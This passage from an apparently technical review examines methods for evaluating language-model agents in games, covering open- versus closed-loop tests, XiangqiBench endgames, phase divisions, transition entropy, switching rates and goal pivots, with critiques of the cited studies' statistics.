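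The results on aggression are harder to interpret. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompts to discourage agents from leaving units in place, and the share of Mistral-Small's orders that left a unit in place fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. With the most aggressive prompt, Devstral-Small won nine of ten full games as France, up from three of ten. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifty. Full games were needed to show that the change in orders led to more wins, though replays of one phase could have shown the change itself.

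They also measured hostile language in 20 full games per model. Qwen3 grew more hostile as games went on, Kimi-K2 started high and levelled off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-Small stayed mild throughout. For three of the four, hostility was closely linked to bad relationships (correlations of −0.75 to −0.93). Qwen3 may be more aggressive than the others, or its games may have put it in more hostile situations. Placing all four models in the same saved positions would help distinguish these explanations.

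### Open-loop tests and closed-loop play

In an *open-loop test*, the agent answers questions about recorded states, and its answers don't change what comes next. Chess puzzles that each ask for one move are an example. In *closed-loop play*, each action shapes the later states. Open-loop tests take few resources to run and give every agent the same questions, but they can badly overestimate how well an agent will play.

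Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that an agent's actions affect what it sees next, which violates the standard statistical learning assumption that examples are independent and come from the same distribution. An agent's errors can therefore lead it into states that a fixed test set does not contain.

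Suppose an agent errs on 2% of the states in a test set taken from expert games. Over 50 moves, that predicts one error. But suppose that after its first error the agent is in unfamiliar territory and errs 20% of the time. The expected number of errors is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{50}\left(0.20 - 0.18 \times 0.98^{\,t-1}\right) \approx 4.3.$$

The test result of 2% is correct for the states it covers, but the agent spends much of the game elsewhere.

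Gonuguntla measured how quickly recorded states stop being relevant. When a different model took over early in a coding task, its first action differed from the recorded one in 74% to 77% of cases, compared with 6% to 35% in the controls. On average, 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps came before the first difference. Scoring the new model on the rest would mean testing it on situations it hadn't reached.

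### XiangqiBench: finding the move and winning the game

Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026), in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, measured the gap between the two kinds of test in Chinese chess, or xiangqi. Their benchmark, XiangqiBench, has 119 endgames, nearly all from one classical collection. In each, the agent plays Red against a strong engine, Pikafish, and can force checkmate. The shortest forced win found by the search is usually nine plies (moves by one side), so Red needs five good moves. In 106 of the positions, Black could force mate if it were Black's turn, so one slow move by Red can lose the game.

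Chai and colleagues tested 12 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In the standard setting, called Sighted, the agent sees the board and the legal moves after every ply and can try out sequences of moves on a copy of the board. Each model played every position three times.

The agents' first move matched the engine's in 26.1% of games, far above the 3.3% expected from random legal moves. But the agents won only 13.9% of the games that began with the engine's move, and 0.8% of the rest. A typical position required four more moves after the first, so a 13.9% win rate is roughly what an agent would achieve if it found each of those moves 61% of the time.

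| Model | First move matches the engine's | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.1% | 22.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.9% | 9.0% |

Gemini won more than twice as many games as the other model, although a test of the first move alone would make the two look nearly equal. Gemini was not reliable either, winning 46 positions at least once but only seven of them in all three attempts.

The agents' practice lines, in which an agent must supply both sides' moves, show one way a plan fails. In 1,677 cases, the agent tested a legal line and then played the line's first move on the real board. In 49.3% of these cases, the defender's reply differed from the one in the line, so the rest of the line no longer applied.

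Two faults in the benchmark affect the exact figures. Pikafish couldn't load two of the positions, so a simpler program defended them, and these two accounted for 39 of the 178 Sighted wins. Without them, the overall win rate would fall from 4.2% to 3.3%. A software error also made the benchmark report after every move that neither side was in check, although winning these positions often depends on giving check. The agents could see the board, but Chai and colleagues acknowledge that correct information might have changed their play. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra were not tested and may well win more of these positions.

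A second setting, called Restricted, showed the board only once and removed the tools for viewing the board, listing legal moves and trying out lines. Its prompt was also different, and described the standard opening position although the game began from an endgame. The average win rate fell from 4.15% to 1.82%, which could be due to the incorrect prompt as well as to the models losing track of the pieces. Of the illegal moves that agents tried on their first turn, 70.5% would have been legal from the standard opening.

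Chai and colleagues therefore ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time, with nearly the same prompt throughout. It covered 20 positions for Gemini and 21 for GPT-5.5, again with three games each:

| Board shown | Tools | Gemini 3.1 Pro wins | GPT-5.5 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every turn | Yes | 48.3% | 39.7% |
| Every turn | No | 33.3% | 25.4% |
| Once | Yes | 35.0% | 34.9% |
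| Once | No | 41.7% | 38.1% |
| Once, original Restricted prompt | No | 20.0% | 9.5% |

With a suitable prompt, both models did almost as well without the board and tools as with them. Most of the original drop evidently came from the prompt and the other feedback. The odd pattern in the middle rows may be partly noise, since each figure is based on about 60 games. A comparison from the same position is fair only if the harness describes that position equally well to both agents.

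### Which states count as critical

Every method that starts from selected states depends on how researchers select them. Duffy and colleagues take the idea of a critical state from Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, who wanted to help people decide when to trust a robot. Huang and colleagues give two definitions. A state is critical if the agent's policy strongly favours a few actions, or if the best action is worth much more than the average one:

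$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t.$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $t$ is a chosen threshold. If four actions are worth 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, the gap is 0.45. If all four are worth 0.6, it is zero.

Both definitions use the agent's own policy or valuations, so they can miss the states that the agent misjudges. Huang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that doesn't treat a pedestrian away from a crossing as critical, so the selected states would leave out one of the car's most dangerous weaknesses. The definitions can also hide differences between agents. Amitai and Amir point out that two good agents often consider the same states important and act alike in them, even if they differ in many others. Selecting the largest disagreements instead makes two similar agents look very different.

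Selecting positions by earlier results creates another bias. For the ablation, Chai and colleagues used only positions that the model had already won at least once. Gemini had won 51.7% of its Sighted games on those positions, compared with 22.1% on the full set. When it replayed them with the board and tools, it won 48.3%. GPT-5.5 fell further, from 50.8% to 39.7%. Some of the original wins were probably lucky, though the prompt and the check information had also changed. If researchers selected positions that A had won and then had B play them, comparing B's results with A's earlier ones would unfairly favour A. Both agents need to play the selected positions afresh, though the selection may still favour A's strengths.

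Software can help choose branch points, but it doesn't remove the bias. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) describes a program that predicts which events in a record would have a large effect if researchers replayed them. Its top five suggestions per record had a recall of 0.93 on unfamiliar kinds of record, without any replays. But the program learns from a fixed procedure for deciding which events have a large effect, so it will tend to miss the same events as that procedure.

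It is safer to fix the selection rule before looking at either agent's results, and to draw states equally from both agents' games or from an independent source. The full set of XiangqiBench positions meets that standard, because no model's play influenced which positions Chai and colleagues included. But every position is a forced win, so the set can't show how often an agent would reach a winning position on its own.

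## Dividing a game into phases

The XiangqiBench endgames cover only the last part of a game. With full trajectories, researchers can compare agents part by part and find, for example, that one opens well and then plays poorly. A *phase* is a stretch of a game in which the situation, or the agent's goal, stays of one kind. Researchers set the boundaries between phases in four ways, which can divide the same game differently. The examples here come from an invented 100-turn game of building and conquest:

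| Way of dividing | Example of a phase | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed windows of turns | Turns 1 to 30 | Agents reach the same situation at different times |
| Game events | From the first city to the third | Some games never reach the event |
| Goals the agent declares | Turns on which the agent states that it is pursuing science | The agent's actions may not match |
| Modes inferred from actions | Turns on which most production goes to troops | Mixed play may fit no label |

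"Phase" has a fifth meaning, borrowed from physics, where a phase transition is an abrupt change such as boiling. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) use the term for a sudden drop in success as a task gets harder. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a puzzle about moving objects between rooms and containers. The model always succeeded when it had 5 things to keep track of and never when it had 20 or more. Using finer steps, they found that the drop came at about 14. The phases here are ranges of difficulty across many tasks, not parts of one game. They chose this puzzle for their main experiments partly because success had dropped sharply in a pilot, but success also collapsed in their two other environments.

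Their data do contain a boundary within each game, the point where the agent's written description of the puzzle becomes unreliable. The agent updated this description after every step, and the researchers compared it with the true state. They examined 82 failed runs by Haiku near the critical difficulty. In 78% of them, the description became unreliable before the agent's first invalid action, and in the rest both happened on the same step. The median lead was two steps.

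### Fixed windows of turns

Fixed windows are the simplest to apply, since they need only the turn number. The scoreboard-trap rates for each tenth of a Freeciv game used them. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Play Ô Ăn Quan?*, applied them to a Vietnamese board game in which players spread tokens around a board and capture them. They gave agents built on Llama models five playing styles, and each style played 50 games against a program that moves at random. These are the average scores:

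| Style | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 | Rounds 21–25 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 28.5 | 28.0 | 19.6 | 22.6 |
| Defensive | 29.1 | 27.3 | 20.5 | 23.5 |
| Quick play | 29.7 | 26.0 | 19.7 | 22.4 |
| Risk taker | 29.5 | 26.4 | 19.4 | 23.0 |
| Strategic control | 30.0 | 25.4 | 21.3 | 22.5 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the strategic-control style leads early but can't maintain its advantage in the middle and late game. The table shows the style last in the middle window but first again in the late one, which doesn't support their claim about the late game.

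Labels such as "Early Game End" suggest that the columns group games by the round in which they finished, rather than splitting each game into successive stages. The overall averages fit this reading. If the columns were scores for successive stages, weighting them by the number of rounds would give strategic control an overall average of 26.4, not 22.5. An average of 22.5 makes sense if at least 70% of its games finished in the last window. In that case, at most about seven of its 50 games finished in the first ten rounds, and its early "lead" is a high average in those few games.

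Researchers can also use stages to organise a close reading of decisions. In *DSGBench*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sort StarCraft II decisions into early, mid and mid-to-late game. In their early example, the agent trained workers, started a second base and prepared to collect gas, but built no defences. They conclude that it stuck to a long-term economic plan and left itself open to an early attack. In the mid-to-late example, they criticise the agent for failing to expand to new resource sites, yet the sequence they print ends with an expansion. Each example has five decisions, while a game took about 450 rounds of interaction on average, so the examples can illustrate a fault but can't show how common it is.

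### Action profiles over time

An *action profile* shows how the mix of actions changes during a game. For action $a$ at step $t$, it is

$$f_t(a) = \frac{\text{number of games in which the agent takes } a \text{ at step } t}{\text{number of games still running at step } t}.$$

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) plots profiles for five models in a grid puzzle. The agent sees only the cells around it and has 200 steps to collect three key fragments and open a door. Besides moving, it can *scan* to see farther for one step, *measure* to reveal hidden cells nearby, or *interact* with the cell in front of it. All three cost energy. Each model played 150 games.

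The four stronger models scanned and measured mostly in the first few steps, then mainly moved. GPT-5 mini did the most early scanning and measuring and interacted more as the game went on. Qwen3 spent much of its energy on early interactions and won only one game.

The later part of such a profile is hard to interpret because games drop out as agents win them. The stronger models' wins took 23 to 85 steps on average, so the profile near step 200 comes mostly from games the agent had not won. Suppose an agent wins half of its games at step 40, interacting on 5% of steps, and never wins the other half, where it interacts on 20% of steps. The profile will show 12.5% up to step 40 and 20% afterwards, even though the agent's behaviour didn't change within any game. GPT-5 mini's late rise in interactions could have the same cause. Plotting won and lost games separately would help to check this.

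Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that GPT-5 mini's early scanning and measuring explain why it needed the fewest steps. But they averaged steps only over won games, and GPT-5 mini won 43 of 150, while the other three strong models each won 57 to 61. It may have won mostly the easier puzzles, which take fewer steps anyway.

### Stages set by game events

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also divided the same games by the number of keys collected. They plotted each agent's actions over the ten steps after it first had zero, one, two or three keys. Scanning and measuring generally declined as the agents collected keys. Several models interacted much more right after the third key, which makes sense because they then had to open the door.

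Like aligning recorded games by event, this division allows for differences in pace. But at the start of the game, it overlaps with the division by step number. Every agent begins with zero keys, so the zero-key profile is the first ten steps of the game. The fall in scanning after the first key could therefore be due to having a key or to having already seen more of the map. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing agents that have different numbers of keys at the same step.

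Qwen3 interacted almost constantly after its third key, but it won only one game, so that profile may rest on very few games.

### Goals the agent declares

Some harnesses prompt the agent for its goal. In the Civilization V benchmark, for example, each model chose which kind of victory to pursue. When the harness doesn't do this, researchers can look for goals in the text the model writes before it acts. Tang and colleagues record intermediate goals this way to help locate important decisions.

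Nguyen and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the agents' explanations of their moves into short-term gain, long-term strategy or ambiguous. The share labelled long-term was 23% for the Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 58% for the one with 8 billion and 65% for the one with 70 billion. The 3-billion model also had the worst results, winning 24% of its games against the 70-billion model and losing 52%. But the 8-billion model nearly matched the 70-billion model, winning 38% of their games and losing 40%, even though a smaller share of its explanations was labelled long-term.

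The labels describe what the model writes about its move, and a model can give a far-sighted explanation for a poor move. Changes in the labels during a game are also ambiguous. The 8-billion-parameter model's explanations shifted towards short-term gain in the final rounds, which may have been sensible because few rounds remained to plan for.

### Strategies inferred from actions

Researchers can ignore the explanations and infer a strategy from the actions alone. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, did this for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, but both do better if both cooperate. Huynh and colleagues looked for four strategies:

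- always cooperate
- always defect
- tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last action
- win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats an action after a good result and switches after a bad one

They trained classifiers on artificial games in which players followed these strategies. When 5% of actions were random errors, the best classifier was about 94% accurate. They then applied it to ten-round games between language models, and kept only the games in which it gave one strategy a probability above 0.9 for each player.

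Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that this filter can remove agents that are changing strategy, mixing strategies or playing inconsistently. A study of phases needs the games these agents play. Suppose an agent cooperates for five rounds and then defects for five while its opponent always cooperates. Its play has two clear phases, but none of the four strategies describes the whole game. The filter would probably remove it, and if it didn't, the single label would hide the change. Such changes are likely in short games with a known end. In a three-player game from the same study, where players choose whether to contribute to a shared pool, cooperation fell towards the end of the ten rounds.

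Some games also fit more than one strategy. If both players cooperate throughout, "always cooperate", tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift all produce the same ten actions. A well-calibrated classifier would divide its probability among the three, and the filter would remove the game. Huynh and colleagues partly address this with fixed rules that give a game every label its actions match. A game can then count towards several strategies, so the percentages they report are shares of labels, not of games.

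By that count, win-stay, lose-shift made up 34.1% of GPT-4o's labels and 46.5% of the largest Llama 3.1 model's. But other findings are inconsistent. The conclusion describes the Llama model as often defaulting to constant defection. The main text links Arabic and Vietnamese prompts to the most defection, while the appendix gives the highest rate to English and links Vietnamese to unconditional cooperation. The appendix may use the classifier's labels without the added rules, in which case the finding about languages depends on the labelling method.

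### Transition matrices and entropy

Once each step has a label, researchers can count how often one mode follows another. In a *transition matrix*, the entry $P_{ij}$ is the share of steps in mode $i$ that are followed by mode $j$, so each row adds up to 1. Here is an invented agent with three modes:

| Current mode | Next: explore | Next: build | Next: attack | Row entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
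| Explore | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.0 bit |
| Build | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.5 bits |
| Attack | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 bit |

The *entropy* of a row measures how uncertain the next mode is:

$$H_i = -\sum_j P_{ij}\log_2 P_{ij}.$$

A row's entropy is 0 if the same mode always comes next, and highest if all modes are equally likely. With three modes, the maximum is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. To get one figure for the agent, researchers can average the row entropies, weighted by the share of steps spent in each mode. In the long run, this agent explores on a quarter of its steps, builds on half and attacks on a quarter, so its average is $0.25 \times 1.0 + 0.5 \times 1.5 + 0.25 \times 1.0 = 1.25$ bits.

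A matrix for the whole game doesn't show when each change happened. Researchers need a separate matrix for each stage to see whether an agent switches differently late in the game, but each matrix will be based on fewer transitions.

*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026) applied entropy to a shooting game in which two teams of two compete to hold a zone. About twice a second, a language model, Gemma 3 27B, chose one of four skills for each of its two players: navigate, fight, secure the zone or retreat. Separately trained programs carried out the skills. The main comparison was a scripted controller that chose among the same four skills by fixed rules.

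Hösch and colleagues report a transition entropy of 3.19 bits for the language model and 2.47 bits for the script. Neither figure can be an average row entropy, because four skills allow at most 2 bits per row. They may be the entropy of pairs of current and next skill, which can reach 4 bits. By that measure, the invented agent would have 2.75 bits instead of 1.25. Pair entropy also rises when an agent divides its time more evenly among its skills, even if its next skill is no harder to predict. Entropies from two studies are comparable only if both used the same formula, the same number of modes and the same time between records.

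### Does higher entropy mean better play?

The definition of entropy gives no reason to expect it to reflect how well an agent plays. An agent that chooses modes at random has the highest possible entropy, and one that repeats a fixed cycle has zero, whether that cycle is an excellent plan or a useless loop.

The results in the shooting game depended on the opponent:

| Opponent | Language model wins | Scripted controller wins |
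|---|---|---|
| Each other (1,000 games) | 46.4% | 51.5% |
| Human teams (90 games each) | 25.6% | 13.3% |

The language model, which had the higher entropy, did slightly worse than the script head to head. The difference wasn't significant ($p = 0.103$), but Hösch and colleagues overstate the result when they call the two statistically equivalent, because the 95% interval runs from a 1-point lead for the language model to an 11-point lead for the script. They list occasional premature switching as one possible reason the language model didn't win more often, and premature switches can also raise entropy.

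Against people, the language model won almost twice as often as the scripted controller. Variety may have helped, because people can learn a routine. Several participants noticed that the scripted players always went for health at the same point, and nine of the 15 participants picked the language model's team as the most human-like. But the two controllers also differed in other ways. The language model's players spent 36.2% of their time fighting, compared with 24.0% for the scripted players, and collected more health. The same 15 people played all 90 games, so the results are less certain than they would be from 90 independent games. A better test would vary how random one controller's choices are and measure its results at each level.

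### Profit now or growth later

Phases matter most when the benefits of a good early decision appear only later. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, tested 34 language models on a management simulation used in business schools. The player runs a battery company for eight years and divides a research budget between an established product, which brings in about 80% of revenue at first, and a new technology. Around year 4, foreign competition cuts sales of the established product. The new technology can grow rapidly, but only after several years of investment.

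The score gives equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the average of 249 MBA students. Later and generally stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored below the earlier models and the students. They made high profits but earned little from the new technology. GPT-5's explanations included a decision to pause all research on the technology because of the long lead times.

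Dismissals explain part of the decline. The simulation fires players who badly miss their sales forecasts or keep losing money, and the later models tended to be fired sooner, which cut their total revenue. But in an easier mode without dismissals, GPT-5 and o3 still made high profits and earned little from the new technology.

The prompt didn't specify what to maximise, so pursuing profit was a reasonable reading of the task. Allen and McDonald therefore ran a version that told the models to focus on the new technology. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly, but still did worse than the best earlier models had with the original prompt. o3-mini got much worse because it neglected the established product and the simulation fired it early. Choosing a different goal evidently doesn't fully explain the later models' low scores, though the size of the gap depends on the prompt and on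 how the score weights growth.

Whole-game totals also don't show whether a model never invested in the new technology or invested too late. Spending before and after the downturn in year 4 would show this. But profit in the first three years would favour the models that neglected growth.

### How moving a boundary changes the result

The choice of boundary can decide which agent looks better. Suppose two players in a similar simulation make these annual profits:

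| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Player B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

If the late phase starts in year 4, A averages 6.4 in that phase and B averages 6.2, so A appears stronger throughout. If it starts in year 5, A averages 5.5 and B averages 6.5, so B appears stronger late in the game.

Nguyen and colleagues defined the middle game as rounds 11 to 20 when analyzing scores, but as rounds 6 to 15 when analyzing the number of planning steps the models wrote per move in the same paper. Rounds 16 to 20 therefore belong to the middle game in one analysis and the late game in the other, which makes it hard to relate a change in planning to a change in scores.

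A researcher can divide 25 rounds into three consecutive windows in 276 ways, and one who tries many of them may well find a division in which a favoured agent leads. Choosing the boundaries before seeing the results prevents this, and so does tying them to a rule of the game, such as the downturn in year 4. Researchers can also report the figures for every turn. In the example, these figures show that B began to earn more than A in year 6, wherever the researcher starts the late phase.

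## How often an agent changes course

To count how often an agent changes course, researchers only need to compare each step with the one before. They don't have to draw boundaries first, as they do when they compare phases.

### The switching rate

The *switching rate* is the share of adjacent steps on which the action or goal differs from the one before. For actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$, it is

$$S = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \mathbf{1}[a_t \neq a_{t-1}],$$

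where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Ten moves contain nine adjacent pairs, and two agents that each play A five times and B five times can have very different rates:

| Sequence | Switches | $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| AAAAABBBBB | 1 of 9 | 0.11 |
| ABABABABAB | 9 of 9 | 1.00 |

The share of A doesn't determine the rate, because the order matters too. To separate the two, let $x_t$ be 1 when the agent plays A and 0 when it plays B. The difference $x_t - x_{t-1}$ is 1 or −1 at a switch and 0 otherwise, so its square counts switches. If $p$ is the share of A, then on average

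$$S = E[(x_t - x_{t-1})^2] = 2p - 2E[x_t x_{t-1}].$$

If $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbouring moves, then $E[x_t x_{t-1}] = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$. Substituting this gives

$$S = 2p(1-p)(1-\rho).$$

The formula assumes that $p$ and $\rho$ stay the same throughout the game, and it is only approximate for a sequence as short as ten moves.

An agent that picks each move independently has $\rho = 0$, so its expected switch rate is $2p(1-p)$. This rate is 0.32 for an agent that plays A 80% of the time, and it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when A and B are equally likely. A long-run rate above 0.5 requires a negative $\rho$, so it rules out independent random choice. A single short game is weaker evidence, because a fair coin gives at least five switches out of nine in half of all games, though it gives all nine in only one game in 512 on average.

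Interpreting a rate below one half requires knowing $p$. Suppose two agents both have $S = 0.4$. If the first plays A half of the time, its $\rho$ is 0.2, so it tends to repeat its previous choice. If the second plays A 80% of the time, its $\rho$ is −0.25, so it switches more than an independent player with the same preference would.

A high rate also doesn't mean that an agent is erratic. The sequence ABABABABAB has the highest possible rate, yet anyone who knows the pattern and one move can predict the rest. ABBAABBAAB is just as regular, but if it continued forever, its rate would be one half, the same as a fair coin's.

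The threshold is higher when there are more than two actions. With $k$ equally likely actions, independent choice gives a switching rate of $1 - 1/k$, which is two thirds for rock-paper-scissors. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) also records the direction of each change in that game. A player can stay with the previous move, upgrade to the move that beats it, or downgrade to the move that loses to it. A player who always upgrades and one who upgrades or downgrades at random both have a switching rate of 1, but an opponent can beat the first every time.

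### Four small models in repeated games

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, measured whether agents switch less when they can exchange messages. They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, pairing each with itself for ten rounds. In each round, both agents chose A or B.

The researchers arranged the same four payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0 points) into four different games. In the prisoner's dilemma, A means cooperating and B means defecting. In Harmony, A earns more points whatever the partner does. In Snowdrift and Stag Hunt, the better choice depends on the partner's choice.

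The researchers presented each game in six ways, for example as a business or team decision. In half of the games, each agent first sent its partner one sentence, which it was free to contradict. They ran 100 pairs for every combination, for a total of 19,200 pairs.

On average, the switching rate was 63.8% without messages and 18.9% with them. The models differed greatly, though. The last two columns show in how many of the 24 combinations of game and presentation messages clearly lowered or raised the rate:

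| Model | Without messages | With messages | Lowered | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.4% | 11.3% | 24 | 0 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 91.7% | 18.2% | 24 | 0 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37.0% | 28.6% | 10 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.0% | 17.5% | 13 | 3 |

Two of these models switched almost every round and the other two about a third of the time, so the average of 63.8% is not typical of any of them. All five increases came in games that the researchers presented as social or team situations.

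Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents switched actions on all nine occasions. This strict alternation could lower their scores. In Harmony, two agents that always choose A earn 5 points each per round, while two that alternate together between A and B average 2.5. Qwen agents averaged 2.37 points without messages and 4.68 with them.

Mutual copying can't explain most of this alternation. Two agents that copy each other's last move alternate only if they start with different actions, and then they always choose opposite ones. But in 73% of the strictly alternating Qwen pairs in Harmony, both agents changed to the same action at the same time. Lorè and colleagues mention that the models may instead be avoiding their last answer. They didn't vary how the prompt presented earlier rounds, so the cause could simply be the layout of the history.

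An agent that always plays A and one that always plays B both have a rate of zero, so a lower rate isn't an improvement by itself. In this experiment, messages also raised the share of A by 18 to 23 percentage points and the average payoff by 0.40 to 1.04 points per round, depending on the game.

### Drift and uncertainty

An agent can switch because its preference has changed or because it had no strong preference to begin with. Let $q$ and $r$ be the probabilities that it chooses A in one round and in the next. If it draws the two actions independently, the chance that they differ is

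$$q(1-r) + r(1-q) = (q-r)^2 + \left[q(1-q) + r(1-r)\right].$$

The squared term is the *drift*, which measures how far the preference moved between the two rounds. The sum in brackets is the *uncertainty*, which measures how undecided the agent was within each round.

Three invented agents show the difference:

| Probability of A in two rounds | Drift | Uncertainty | Expected switching |
|---|---|---|---|
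| 0.9, then 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.5, then 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9, then 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Uncertainty can't exceed 0.5, so any expected switching above that must involve drift. Lowering the temperature would make only the first agent steadier. It would not help the second, whose two options are exactly tied, and it would make the third alternate even more reliably.

A game record shows only the action the agent took, so this calculation needs the model's probabilities. Lorè and colleagues could read them because the models they used have open weights. For each combination, they took 20 games that included messages, kept the earlier rounds fixed, and recalculated the probabilities for each decision with different text just before it.

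For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Of this, 4.2 points came from less drift and 8.7 from less uncertainty. Four irrelevant sentences, such as "The sky is blue", reduced expected switching by 7.4 points, nearly all through less uncertainty. Almost any text apparently made Qwen more decisive, but only a relevant message did much to keep its preference steady from one round to the next. But when the prompt presented the irrelevant sentences as the partner's message, expected switching rose by 8.2 points.

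These open-loop results can differ a lot from closed-loop play. Granite's switching rate fell by 73.5 points when its agents exchanged messages throughout a game, but in the replays the latest message had no clear effect on its expected switching. Its agents probably became steadier over earlier rounds, which the replays held fixed.

In another experiment, the researchers altered Qwen's internal activations as it played the prisoner's dilemma, removing a component that distinguishes cooperative messages from selfish ones. The switching rate rose from 6% to 70%. Most individual choices remained confident, so the model was alternating rather than choosing at random. The researchers didn't compare this with removing a random component, so the effect may not be specific to the one they chose.

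### Changing goals in Civilization V

In long games, changes of goal are often more informative than changes of action. A *pivot* is a turn on which an agent changes its declared or inferred goal. In the Civilization V benchmark, the language models declare which kind of victory they are pursuing, so Chen and colleagues could count pivots directly. They left out the first 25 turns because changes in that period would add noise.

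The agents divided their time differently among the four victory types. Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 65.0% of the game pursuing science in the Simple harness and 77.6% in the Briefed one. GPT-OSS-120B spent 51.7% of its time on diplomacy in the Briefed harness. The MiniMax agents split most of their time between culture (36% to 42%) and conquest (33%).

*Commitment* is how much more an agent concentrates its time on its main goal than the built-in AI does. Sonnet was 17.3 to 21.5 percentage points more committed than the built-in AI, but this didn't clearly help it. The more committed version, Briefed, was rated 99 points below Simple, though that may have been because of the summaries Briefed received.

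Time shares and commitment don't show how often an agent pivots, because they ignore the order of events. An agent that pursues science for 100 turns and then culture for 100 has the same time shares as one that alternates between them every turn.

Most language models made 2 to 6 pivots per game, while the built-in AI made about 19.6. In a 300-turn game, 19.6 pivots would mean a change on only about 7% of the turns counted. Part of the gap may come from the harness, which on every turn shows the language model its current strategy and its stated reasons for it, and offers a tool that leaves everything unchanged.

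The built-in AI pivoted most, and no language model consistently beat it, so frequent pivots are not a fault in themselves. They aren't necessarily a strength either. The built-in AI also chose the null agent's goals, but those goals had almost no effect on the rest of the null agent's play, and the null agent had the lowest rating of all.

Chen and colleagues also checked each agent's estimated chance of winning when it pivoted. Most pivots came when the estimate was below 12.5%, the average for an eight-player game. They conclude that the models mainly change goals in reaction to trouble.

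That is plausible, but the threshold makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Suppose one player has a 65% chance of winning and the other seven have 5% each. Seven of the eight players are below the average, so if everyone pivoted at random, seven eighths of the pivots would come from below-average players. It would be better to compare an agent's estimates on pivot turns with its estimates on all other turns. Chen and colleagues report that most of the models pivoted from worse positions than the built-in AI did, which is stronger evidence.

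Each model's changes between particular goals were similar in both harnesses, with an average correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.07 between different models. The goals an agent moves between therefore seem to depend mostly on the model. But these counts don't show whether the pivots improved the agents' chances.

### Revising a plan after a loss

*Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring whether a change helps. In its benchmark, AdvGameBench, a model submits a complete plan for a tower-defence game, a card battle or a turn-based fight. A simulator plays out the plan and reports the result, and the model can then revise the plan for the next round.

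They measure how often a model submits a new plan after a failure, and call this the over-correction risk rate. The *correction success rate* is the share of revisions that turn a loss into a win or remove a rule violation. These are the averages for five of the 12 models:

| Model | Revised after failure | Successful revisions | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 24.5% | 78.6% | 74.7% |
| o3 | 40.0% | 73.7% | 74.2% |
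| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.7% | 61.6% | 52.5% |
| Qwen-Max | 48.9% | 16.9% | 30.5% |
| Qwen-Plus | 81.6% | 24.3% | 25.6% |

Across all 12 models, the correlation between the first two columns is −0.51, with $p = 0.093$, so it isn't statistically significant. The paper gives −0.34 for the same pair in another section, but its table of results supports −0.51. The correlation also depends heavily on o3-mini, and weakens to −0.31 without it.

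Yuan and colleagues conclude that precise revisions matter more than frequent ones. That may be true, but a stronger model is more likely to win its next round whatever it changes, so correction success partly measures general strength. Revising a plan that has just lost is also not excessive, because the simulator is deterministic and the same plan would lose again to the same opposing plan. A fairer test would play the old plan and the new one against the same opponent.

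### When the opponent or the environment changes

Another way to test adaptation is to change the situation at a known moment and watch the response. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) does this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by replacing the opponent's strategy partway through. According to the paper's table, the best language model took 3.7 rounds to recover and human players took 5.4.

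This is weak evidence that models adapt faster. Only ten people took part, and the paper's introduction says that the models adapted more slowly than people. The payoffs are also puzzling. After the change, the model cooperated on 66.8% of its moves. Cooperation earns at most 3 points and defection at most 5, so its average could not exceed

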